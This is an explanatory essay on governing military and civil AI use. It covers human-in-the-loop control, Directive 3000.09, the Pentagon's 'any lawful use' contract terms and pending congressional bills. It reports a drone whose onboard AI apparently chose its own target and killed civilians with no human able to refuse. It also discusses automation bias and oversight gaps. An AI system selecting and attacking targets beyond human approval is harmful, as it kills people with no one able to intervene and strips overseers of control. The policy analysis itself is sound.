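# Governing military and civil AI use: stated purpose, human authority and democratic control

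## The three principles and the systems they govern

Armed forces and civil authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, plan operations and watch people. Most of the software involved is decision-support systems, which gather information, rank it or recommend actions while a person formally decides. Forces in Gaza and Ukraine have increasingly used these systems, according to Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*. Deccan Herald's *AI warfare*, an opinion article, describes a newer case in which the United States and Israel reportedly struck more than a thousand sites in Iran, using tools such as Claude, a general-purpose language model from the American company Anthropic, to combine human intelligence, satellite images and targeting data. Civil authorities also buy general-purpose models, so the rules for military AI and for government AI in general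 often overlap.

Proposals for governing these systems rest on three principles. *Transparency of purpose* requires stating what a system is for, who may use it and on whom, in a form that someone outside the unit using it can check. *Human sovereignty over AI* means that people keep the information, time, competence and power to accept, reject or stop what a system proposes, and are accountable for the result. *Democratic safeguards* are the laws, legislative approvals, courts, auditors and public reports that bind the executive's use of AI, including the terms on which civil and military bodies share it.

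No known treaty sets out the three principles together under these names. They combine rules from defence policies, purchasing contracts, summit declarations and international humanitarian law. That law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

### What the principles ask, and of whom

Transparency of purpose begins with the minister, who has to state a system's purpose narrowly enough for an inspector to check whether its use complies. An inspector could compare "flagging vehicles within five kilometres of this base, for its guard officers" with the system's records, whereas "analysing drone video" excludes almost nothing. The commander then keeps to that purpose or asks for a new approval. Analysts have to know the purpose as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*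 (2022) includes a system's purposes, and the situations in which nobody should use it, among the things staff may need to understand. Suppliers have to provide the documentation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, under which software teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use. The instruction covers writing software, not targeting, but an outside check on a targeting system would need similar records. Without them, nobody can easily spot function creep, the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes other than the approved one.

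Human sovereignty applies first to the analyst, who needs the underlying evidence and enough time to examine it. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A commander needs the authority to refuse. British policy goes further and directs the duty holder, the official who answers for a risk to life, to decline responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. Suppliers must provide working controls. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US directive on the subject, requires interfaces that trained operators readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The minister must decide in advance how much error is tolerable, as the example of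 a guarded camp below illustrates.

Under the third principle, the minister seeks authority in law and answers to the legislature for how the armed forces use it. Commanders and analysts keep records that a court or auditor could follow and do not give data to another agency without a legal basis. The supplier opens its contract and product to inspection. Some suppliers want a larger role and write limits on use into their contracts or build them into their models. These limits are called supplier restrictions. An "all lawful uses" term instead lets the military use a purchased model for anything the law permits. The US General Services Administration has drafted a similar term for civilian AI contracts (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026, *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*).

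Civil-military coordination is the sharing of systems, data, staff or tasks between armed forces and civil bodies. For example, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that covers counter-drone equipment. Military approvers of this equipment must now draw on clearances that other federal agencies have already given for the same component or use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also backs AI-driven software that allocates radio spectrum across the US government, according to the official release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

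Civilian control is the authority of elected leaders over the armed forces. Under the directive on autonomous weapons, for example, two appointed civilian under secretaries and the second-ranking military officer must approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. A country can have firm civilian control and still let data flow between its army and its police with little check, because both answer to the same executive.

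### One target, from sensor to strike

Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, describe an assistance system for guarding a military camp. They work for the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research institute IOSB, so they write as builders of such tools.

A wide-area camera films the ground around the camp. Software detects two moving objects inside the outer perimeter and roughly classifies them as a fast-moving vehicle and a group of people. After a threat analysis, the officer on duty sees both events on a map. If there were two hundred events instead of two, the software's ranking would determine which ones the officer ever looked at. Steerable cameras supply close-up footage of the vehicle, and the system displays its assessment, an explanation and a recommended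 countermeasure next to the footage.

So far AI has done the detection, classification, threat analysis and recommendation, while the officer has watched and clicked. Any of these steps can contain an error that isn't apparent. In the same paper's naval example, software analysing a submarine's periscope view cannot determine whether a fishing boat is military or civilian. A heat map of the image regions behind each score shows that a harpoon had pushed the score towards "military".

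If the recommendation is to open fire, a legal check comes next. A commander, usually with a legal adviser, asks whether the vehicle is a military objective, what civilian harm the strike would cause and whether the rules of engagement allow it. AI can be used here too, as in Anneken and colleagues' third scenario, where a chat assistant that takes the rules of engagement into account helps an operator find an eligible target. The commander then approves or refuses the strike, and if it is approved, a crew carries it out. Approval is the formal human decision, and the law holds the person who makes it responsible.

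People also decided earlier how sensitive the alarm should be. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand vehicles pass the camp in a month and ten carry attackers. A sensitive setting catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which gives the guards nine real alarms and about fifty false ones. A stricter setting wrongly flags only 1 per cent, or about ten vehicles, but catches only six of the ten carrying attackers, so four get through instead of one. No setting removes both kinds of error. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that this balance has to reflect doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, and that individual operators cannot strike it consistently in the field. Ministers and senior commanders should therefore choose the setting, because the supplier's default will apply if they do not.

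Several military writers distrust the assurance that a human approves every strike. A contributor to Breaking Defense (2026) calls it wrong because algorithms may have already positioned forces and prioritized targets by the time a human gives approval. Writers at the US National Defense University's INSS make a similar point about intelligence and surveillance work, where options picked by a machine can narrow what people consider before they begin their review. Neither piece measures how often this changes a decision.

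### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In a reported example from July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), relaying *The New York Times*, says that operators programmed the drone to fly to the area and that onboard AI, running on a commercial Nvidia chip, then chose the object to hit. This account comes from Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage, which is better evidence of the drone's hardware than of how it selected its target. If the account is right, nobody had an opportunity to see the chosen target and refuse the strike, whereas the guard officer at the camp does have an opportunity to refuse.

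Specialists distinguish systems by a person's place relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The US definition of an autonomous weapon includes supervised systems that an operator can override, according to a footnote in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*.

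These labels fit single tasks better than whole systems. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett treat human involvement as a spectrum that depends on a person's position, which tasks they control and when they step in. At the camp, the officer is in the loop for opening fire and more or less out of it for detection. The British ministry adds that people can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand. Its example is a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a human could react.

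Governments do not agree on the standard for people's role in the use of force. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its policy, many other states and campaigners use "meaningful human control", and Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, Australia's coalition partners use three formulas. There is also no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

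The strictest written rules apply only to weapons, so it matters a great deal whether a system counts as one. The US directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, a program that only ranks targets for a staff officer does not need the senior approvals, even if every name on its list leads to a strike. Weapons reviews have a similar focus. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check the legality of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before use, and Deccan Herald's article observes that states devised these reviews for discrete things such as missiles and aircraft.

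### What the published lists contain

Four lists of principles recur in debates about military AI. The American list is the oldest. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, spent 15 months drafting it, and the adopted text appears in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The department changed some of the wording. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted version covers only their development, deployment and use. NATO followed in 2021, and the UK followed in 2022 after consulting more than a hundred experts. The Blueprint for Action (2024) came from REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI. It has the widest scope of the four and is the only one to single out decision support for combat as deserving particular policy attention.

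| List | Transparency of purpose | Human sovereignty | Democratic safeguards | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2020 | "explicit, well-defined uses"; auditable methods, for "relevant personnel" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; ability to "disengage or deactivate" | None | Internal policy; the 2023 directive applies it to AI in weapon systems |
| NATO, 2021, as summarised by Anneken and colleagues | Explainability, traceability | Responsibility, accountability, governability | Lawfulness only | An alliance strategy, not a treaty |
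| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Uses "as transparent as possible", within national security limits | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | "democratic values" in the preamble; no role for Parliament | Internal policy; leaves existing legal duties as they are |
| REAIM, 2024 | Personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" outputs | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | "robust national oversight mechanisms"; "legislation as appropriate" | No; it invites states to join |

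The American, British and REAIM texts all include human responsibility. They treat purpose less fully. Most of the wording concerns whether the armed forces' own staff understand a system, and only the British text mentions openness with the public about what systems do and how the ministry intends to use them. Part of the problem is that governments mean different things by "transparency", according to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on the subject, and secrecy makes outside evaluation difficult in any case. Democratic safeguards are almost absent. REAIM includes oversight mechanisms only as a topic for further discussion, and none of the three texts sets rules for transferring a system to a police force or another civil body. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, has published the criticism that such frameworks consist of broad, often ambiguous principles that deal poorly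 with the shrinking human role in targeting.

The five American principles of 2020 have since lost influence. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered "any lawful use" language added to its AI contracts within 180 days and told its AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Hegseth put this under the heading of clarifying "Responsible AI", but the memorandum neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not expressly rescind the older preference for meaningful human control, and warns that confusion could follow if commanders interpret it differently or choose to ignore it. In April the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued three guiding principles of its own,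 none of which mentions human judgement: "Meeting the Mission", which favours vendors whose models serve any lawful purpose, "Mission-Driven Agility" and "Foundational Readiness".

It is hard to tell from outside how much the older guidance affects practice, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo rather than a department instruction, but said that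 people building AI tools at the Pentagon understood them to be important.

Civil agencies have firmer prohibitions on paper. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output to make an arrest, conduct a search or deny benefits. A revised directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, if law and government-wide policy allow it, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

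Several sets of AI principles have appeared abroad. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-based weapons, clear chains of command and the exchange of information on national oversight. The United States and China did not sign, according to Digi24's *Război la viteză extremă* (2026). Japan's defence ministry published five principles on 27 November that keep decisions and responsibility with people and call for transparency and accountability. They also warn against excessive dependence on particular products or companies, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*. The Dumfries House Principles, a general statement on AI that grew out of a meeting convened by King Charles, followed a week later. They call for human accountability, and IT-Online's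 *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

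## The case for leaving every lawful use to government and commanders

In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress, the president appoints civilian leaders over the armed forces, and those leaders direct the commanders. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with "our democratic process" and ends with the people who carry out the mission. AI companies have no place in that chain. If a supplier decides that its model may not help plan a certain kind of strike, unelected people whom voters cannot remove have overruled people who answer to voters.

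The argument also relies on existing law, which limits force regardless of the tools a unit uses. An attack on a civilian bus is unlawful whether an officer found the bus with binoculars or with a ranking program. On this view, separate AI rules add little protection and could do harm if they denied a commander the tool that would have distinguished the bus from a troop carrier.

Commanders also need to know that a model will work when they need it. If suppliers write different usage policies, a planning staff could discover in the middle of an operation that one model will assess a target and another will refuse. The White House therefore told national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

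### What the Pentagon ordered

Hegseth turned this view into purchasing policy in his strategy memorandum of 9 January, one of three that the department issued together, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department's head of acquisition had until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so the order covers office chatbots as well as targeting tools. Hegseth did not define "lawful" or say who would settle disagreements with suppliers about its meaning.

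Other parts of the memorandum loosen internal controls. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's chief digital and AI office can direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who denies the office's own data requests must justify the denial within seven days. The office must also get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release.

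The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic named Dalton, who objects that the contract language and the data authority together effectively end data ownership inside the department, because a contractor could use intelligence data for any lawful purpose. Dalton treats the clause as a licence for the contractor, but Hegseth's order governs what the military may do with a model, so the danger Dalton describes would depend on how the department words each contract.

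Before the January order, a supplier could offer a model under its ordinary usage policy, and the department could accept the limits or buy elsewhere. The department's standard terms now exclude such limits, so the supplier has to give them up. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected the new terms because they removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. In May the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to run AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

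Trump's June memorandum added a penalty for companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies must end contracts with them as far as the law permits, and the penalty extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum's wording on suppliers concerns their power to cut off or alter a system, and the phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* nevertheless describes the penalty as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A supplier that merely declines a contract term might dispute that reading.

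### The internal checks

If suppliers have no say, the Department of Defense must rely on its own checks. The most detailed is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and the current text on 25 January 2023. Trump ordered an update within 90 days of his June memorandum and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

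The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the 2023 text, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

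Senior officials review autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering sign the first review, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. They also check test results, training and the legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

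Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects ("materiel targets") and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction to objects;
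- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the system and the expected duration, according to a summary in the policy database AGORA.

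Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the conditions or that the department had waived the review for those that did. Later statements were more ambiguous.

The legal weapons review is a separate step. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so its reviews rest on its own directives rather than the protocol's Article 36. Directive 3000.09 requires a review under domestic and international law when the department buys or modifies autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. For a weapon that needs senior approval, the department's general counsel helps coordinate a preliminary review before development and a completed one before fielding.

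Hegseth has shortened legal review for counter-drone equipment. His memorandum of 28 September says that lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that services should share completed reviews, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, ExecutiveGov reports. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new version in November, so some details may have changed. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that resembles one already cleared, but may be too short for a program whose errors show only in unusual conditions.

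Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against what units may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. When a commander considers using force, military lawyers advise on those rules and on the particular strike. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon it covers to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but those duties apply to every strike, with or without the directive.

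### What a target-recommendation tool would trigger

If the guarded camp's software ranks approaching vehicles by threat, the checks that apply depend on how the ranking connects to a gun.

| Arrangement | Directive 3000.09 | Senior review | Weapons review under the directive | Law of war and rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate program ranks vehicles; the officer picks one and orders a crew to fire | Does not apply, if the program is not part of a weapon system | No | No | Apply to the strike |
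| The gun's own controls show the ranking; the officer selects each vehicle | Applies: semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes | Apply to the strike |
| The gun fires at the top-ranked vehicle without further approval | Applies: autonomous weapon | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Yes | Apply to the strike |

The directive excludes non-weapon systems, so it does not cover the separate program. If the same ranking is built into the gun, the Department of Defense treats it as one function of a semi-autonomous weapon, a definition that expressly includes cuing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. The developers must then provide realistic tests, a readable interface and trained operators, and lawyers must review the purchase. The directive requires none of this for the separate program, even though its list may be identical and a mistake in it could kill the same people. Other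 departmental policies may require some testing, and a cautious lawyer could treat the program as part of the weapon it serves. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary.

The third arrangement is autonomous even if the officer watches and can stop the gun. It might be exempt if it defends the camp by shooting down incoming drones, but not if it picks out groups of people on foot. Under one of the directive's stricter rules, approving a category in advance does not count as selecting a target. An officer who chooses a particular column of vehicles has selected a target, but one who tells the gun to hit any pickup truck of a given model has left the selection to the gun, which triggers the senior review.

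The directive does less to prevent hurried approvals. In the second arrangement, the officer must keep control over target selection, but the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for each choice. An officer who accepts two hundred recommendations in an hour could still count as operating a semi-autonomous weapon. The reviewing lawyers, training and the general requirement for human judgement might prevent such hurried approvals, but senior officials would not have to examine the weapon.

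Software changes widen the difference. A substantial change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. The directive sets no equivalent requirement for the separate ranking program, and if that program runs on a commercial model, Hegseth's 30-day target encourages the department to replace the model often. The approval a commander remembers may then have been given for software that behaved differently.

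CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system itself, which would bring the separate program under the directive. Trump's memorandum could also narrow the gap. It ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120 days. Officials were to add a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much the new rules cover.

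### How much "lawful" rules out

A promise to permit only lawful uses restricts no more than the law does. If no statute forbids analysts to buy location records of people in the United States, running a model over those records is lawful, even if many voters would object. Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which mostly restates existing limits. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The criticism is fair insofar as the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, but presidential memoranda routinely disclaim such rights, and the underlying laws remain enforceable.

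When it is unclear whether a new use is lawful, the executive also gets to decide first. Its own department lawyers will usually determine whether to go ahead, and a court may never consider the question if nobody outside knows about the use. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier as one of the few outsiders who might have noticed.

Much of what restrains the department is policy rather than statute. The defence secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the president has told him to. On a plain reading, the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements could extend to a directive's testing rules, although Hegseth did not name Directive 3000.09. Congress might not be told of such a waiver, because the notification law covers waivers issued under Directive 3000.09 itself. The case for leaving every lawful use to the executive therefore depends partly on checks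 that the executive can relax without making any use unlawful.

Elections are a weak remedy when voters do not know what the armed forces are doing. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Three years later, the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

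In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg News report, describes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Its drafters acknowledge serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not contain. The document is unclassified, yet the latest edition the public can read dates from 2018. It is hard to argue that withholding a general doctrine protects operations when the department let people read earlier editions online.

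Even a well-informed electorate votes on many issues at once, and the people most exposed to a mistaken strike usually live abroad and have no vote. The law of war protects them, but they depend on the attacking state to apply it.

### The defenders' reply

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that is accurate, the revised doctrine describes a possible future, and current practice is stricter than the directive requires. But the department could change that practice without breaking any rule. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and gave more attention to reducing civilian harm.

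Defenders can also answer that secrecy does not end elected control, because members of Congress, who are also elected, can receive classified information that voters cannot. Through the waiver notices, for example, committees learn of an exception without an enemy learning of it. However, the notices cover only decisions to waive the review, so if officials conclude that a ranking program is not a weapon system, there is no waiver to report.

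The defenders have a better answer to the idea of a supplier's veto. Companies also interpret their usage policies in private, and their customers and investors did not elect them to decide on matters of war. Replacing an official's secret judgement with a company's would give voters no more control, and it would add the risk that a system fails when soldiers need it. Critics have to argue that it is worth having a second party able to refuse, even if that party has no democratic mandate.

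The electoral argument is weaker against rules added by Congress, which is also elected. A statute requiring the department to test target-ranking software would come from elected officials, as the president's memorandum did. A Senate panel has already approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Defenders can reply that Congress may forbid a use at any time, so leaving it lawful is also a choice by elected officials. This reply is persuasive for uses Congress knows about.

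## The case for limits set and checked by legislatures

The executive can withdraw any rule it made alone, including Directive 3000.09. People who want legislatures to set the limits on military AI begin their case with this weakness. If an act of Congress required the department to test target-ranking software, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the test, and a secretary who disliked it would have to persuade both chambers to repeal the requirement.

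Supporters of this view accept that elected leaders should command the armed forces. They object to a single branch writing the limits, interpreting them and judging in private whether it has kept to them. A statute alone would not prevent this, so they also want auditors and testers whom commanders do not control, reports to the legislature, and funding that lawmakers can withhold until they get answers.

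In the United States, Congress usually sets these limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises most defence spending, though a separate appropriations act provides the money. The act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and ordered a standard framework for assessing the Defense Department's models, according to LawAI. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October, urged Congress to go further in the act for fiscal 2027. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions of that act as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

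### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The committee wants the department to build the weapons it is regulating, since the main section, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), begins by making it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities".

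Five general duties come next, and they follow the department's five principles of 2020 almost one for one, with small changes. A duty to minimise unintended bias has become a duty to ensure accuracy. The list also omits the 2020 wording on "explicit, well-defined uses" and the mention of auditable methods, which were the two phrases closest to transparency of purpose.

Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Arms Control Today notes that the first phrase, which comes from the directive, has lacked a clear definition. The draft sorts weapons into two levels of human judgment, but these levels grade the danger a weapon poses if it fails. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life or safety, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Neither definition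 specifies how long an officer should examine a recommendation or what evidence to demand.

The levels for other AI use a different test. A program reaches Level 2 if it handles data protected by American privacy or health-records law, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the program's mission. Software that ranks targets abroad would probably qualify because its failure would harm the mission. The definition does not include the danger to people wrongly placed on the software's list.

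**Means of intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop its use of force at all stages of a mission, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. But each requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If a drone is designed to fly without a radio link because the enemy jams radio, nobody can supervise it in flight, and the department could argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate. A bill by the Democratic senator Mark Kelly, available on GovInfo, contains the same qualifiers, so they were not simply a concession to Republicans.

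Systems must keep records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an engagement. At the guarded camp, an investigator could then see the ranking, the footage the officer opened and how many seconds passed before approval. These records would expose an officer who accepted two hundred recommendations in an hour, though only afterwards. "Decision logic" will be harder to supply for a neural network, because a log of its inputs and scores does not explain why it produced those scores.

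**Review before use.** Arms Control Today describes the draft as codifying the directive's review process, but some of the draft's details are stricter than the directive's and others are looser.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What officials review | Autonomous weapons, with four exempt groups | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", subject to exemptions |
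| Who approves | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | One under secretary, or the secretary's designee, after consulting the vice chairman |
| When approval lapses | After a substantial change to the weapon or its use | After three years |
| Who can change the rule | The defence secretary | Congress |

Unless an exemption applied, the separate program that ranks vehicles for the camp's officer would need a review for the first time. Officials would have to confirm that it had a legal review, realistic test plans and a way to detect changes in its data, surroundings and use, which would give some protection against function creep. However, fewer people would have to agree, and the draft treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. A ranking program built on a commercial model could change models many times in three years, so the value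 of the review would depend on how often officials called the new version similar.

The draft requires routine testing throughout a system's life. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work under combat conditions, would have to ensure that systems perform as expected against enemies who adapt.

The department would keep an incident repository with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If safeguards stop a strike on a farmer's truck at the last moment, nobody is hurt, but the next unit with the same software needs to know about it. Operators would also have a way to report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal.

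**Nuclear launch.** The draft forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. As worded, the ban covers only the decision itself, so software could still classify a missile warning or recommend a response to the person who decides.

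### The House text and the rival bills

The House Armed Services Committee addressed decision support more directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, members worried about AI-generated target lists and operational plans, and their version of the bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. The committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also has sections on AI incident reporting and on updating the department's autonomy policy.

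Several stand-alone bills go beyond both texts. Senator Adam Schiff's bill covers systems that identify, recommend or prioritise targets as well as those that attack them, and would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each engagement, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. Naming a commander would make it harder to blame an error on the staff as a whole.

The most concrete check is in a bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after enactment. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that missile defence would be exempt. At the camp, a guard with binoculars would satisfy the rule, but a second program analysing the same footage would not. This distinction is sensible because two programs with similar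 training can make the same mistake. However, the rule would be hard to meet deep in enemy territory, where there may be no guard, and someone would have to decide whether a photograph sharpened by software counted as a non-AI source.

The same bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use. Because of the "or", having a person merely watch a weapon that fires by itself could satisfy this requirement. The sponsors' argument is stricter than the bill's wording. "No machine should ever be given the power to decide to kill" a person on its own, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

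Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Arms Control Today judges the draft's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. Both can be right, since a broad ban may leave government lawyers to decide the hard cases. For example, an analyst who runs a model over purchased location records might claim to be studying traffic, not tracking anyone. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* lists privacy impact assessments among the draft's measures, and these would at least make officials write such a claim down before a program started.

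### Where the bill stands after the elections

None of this is law. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senate Democrats, who had written most of the AI text, blocked the motion over the size of the defence budget and the conflict with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 216 to 212, and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

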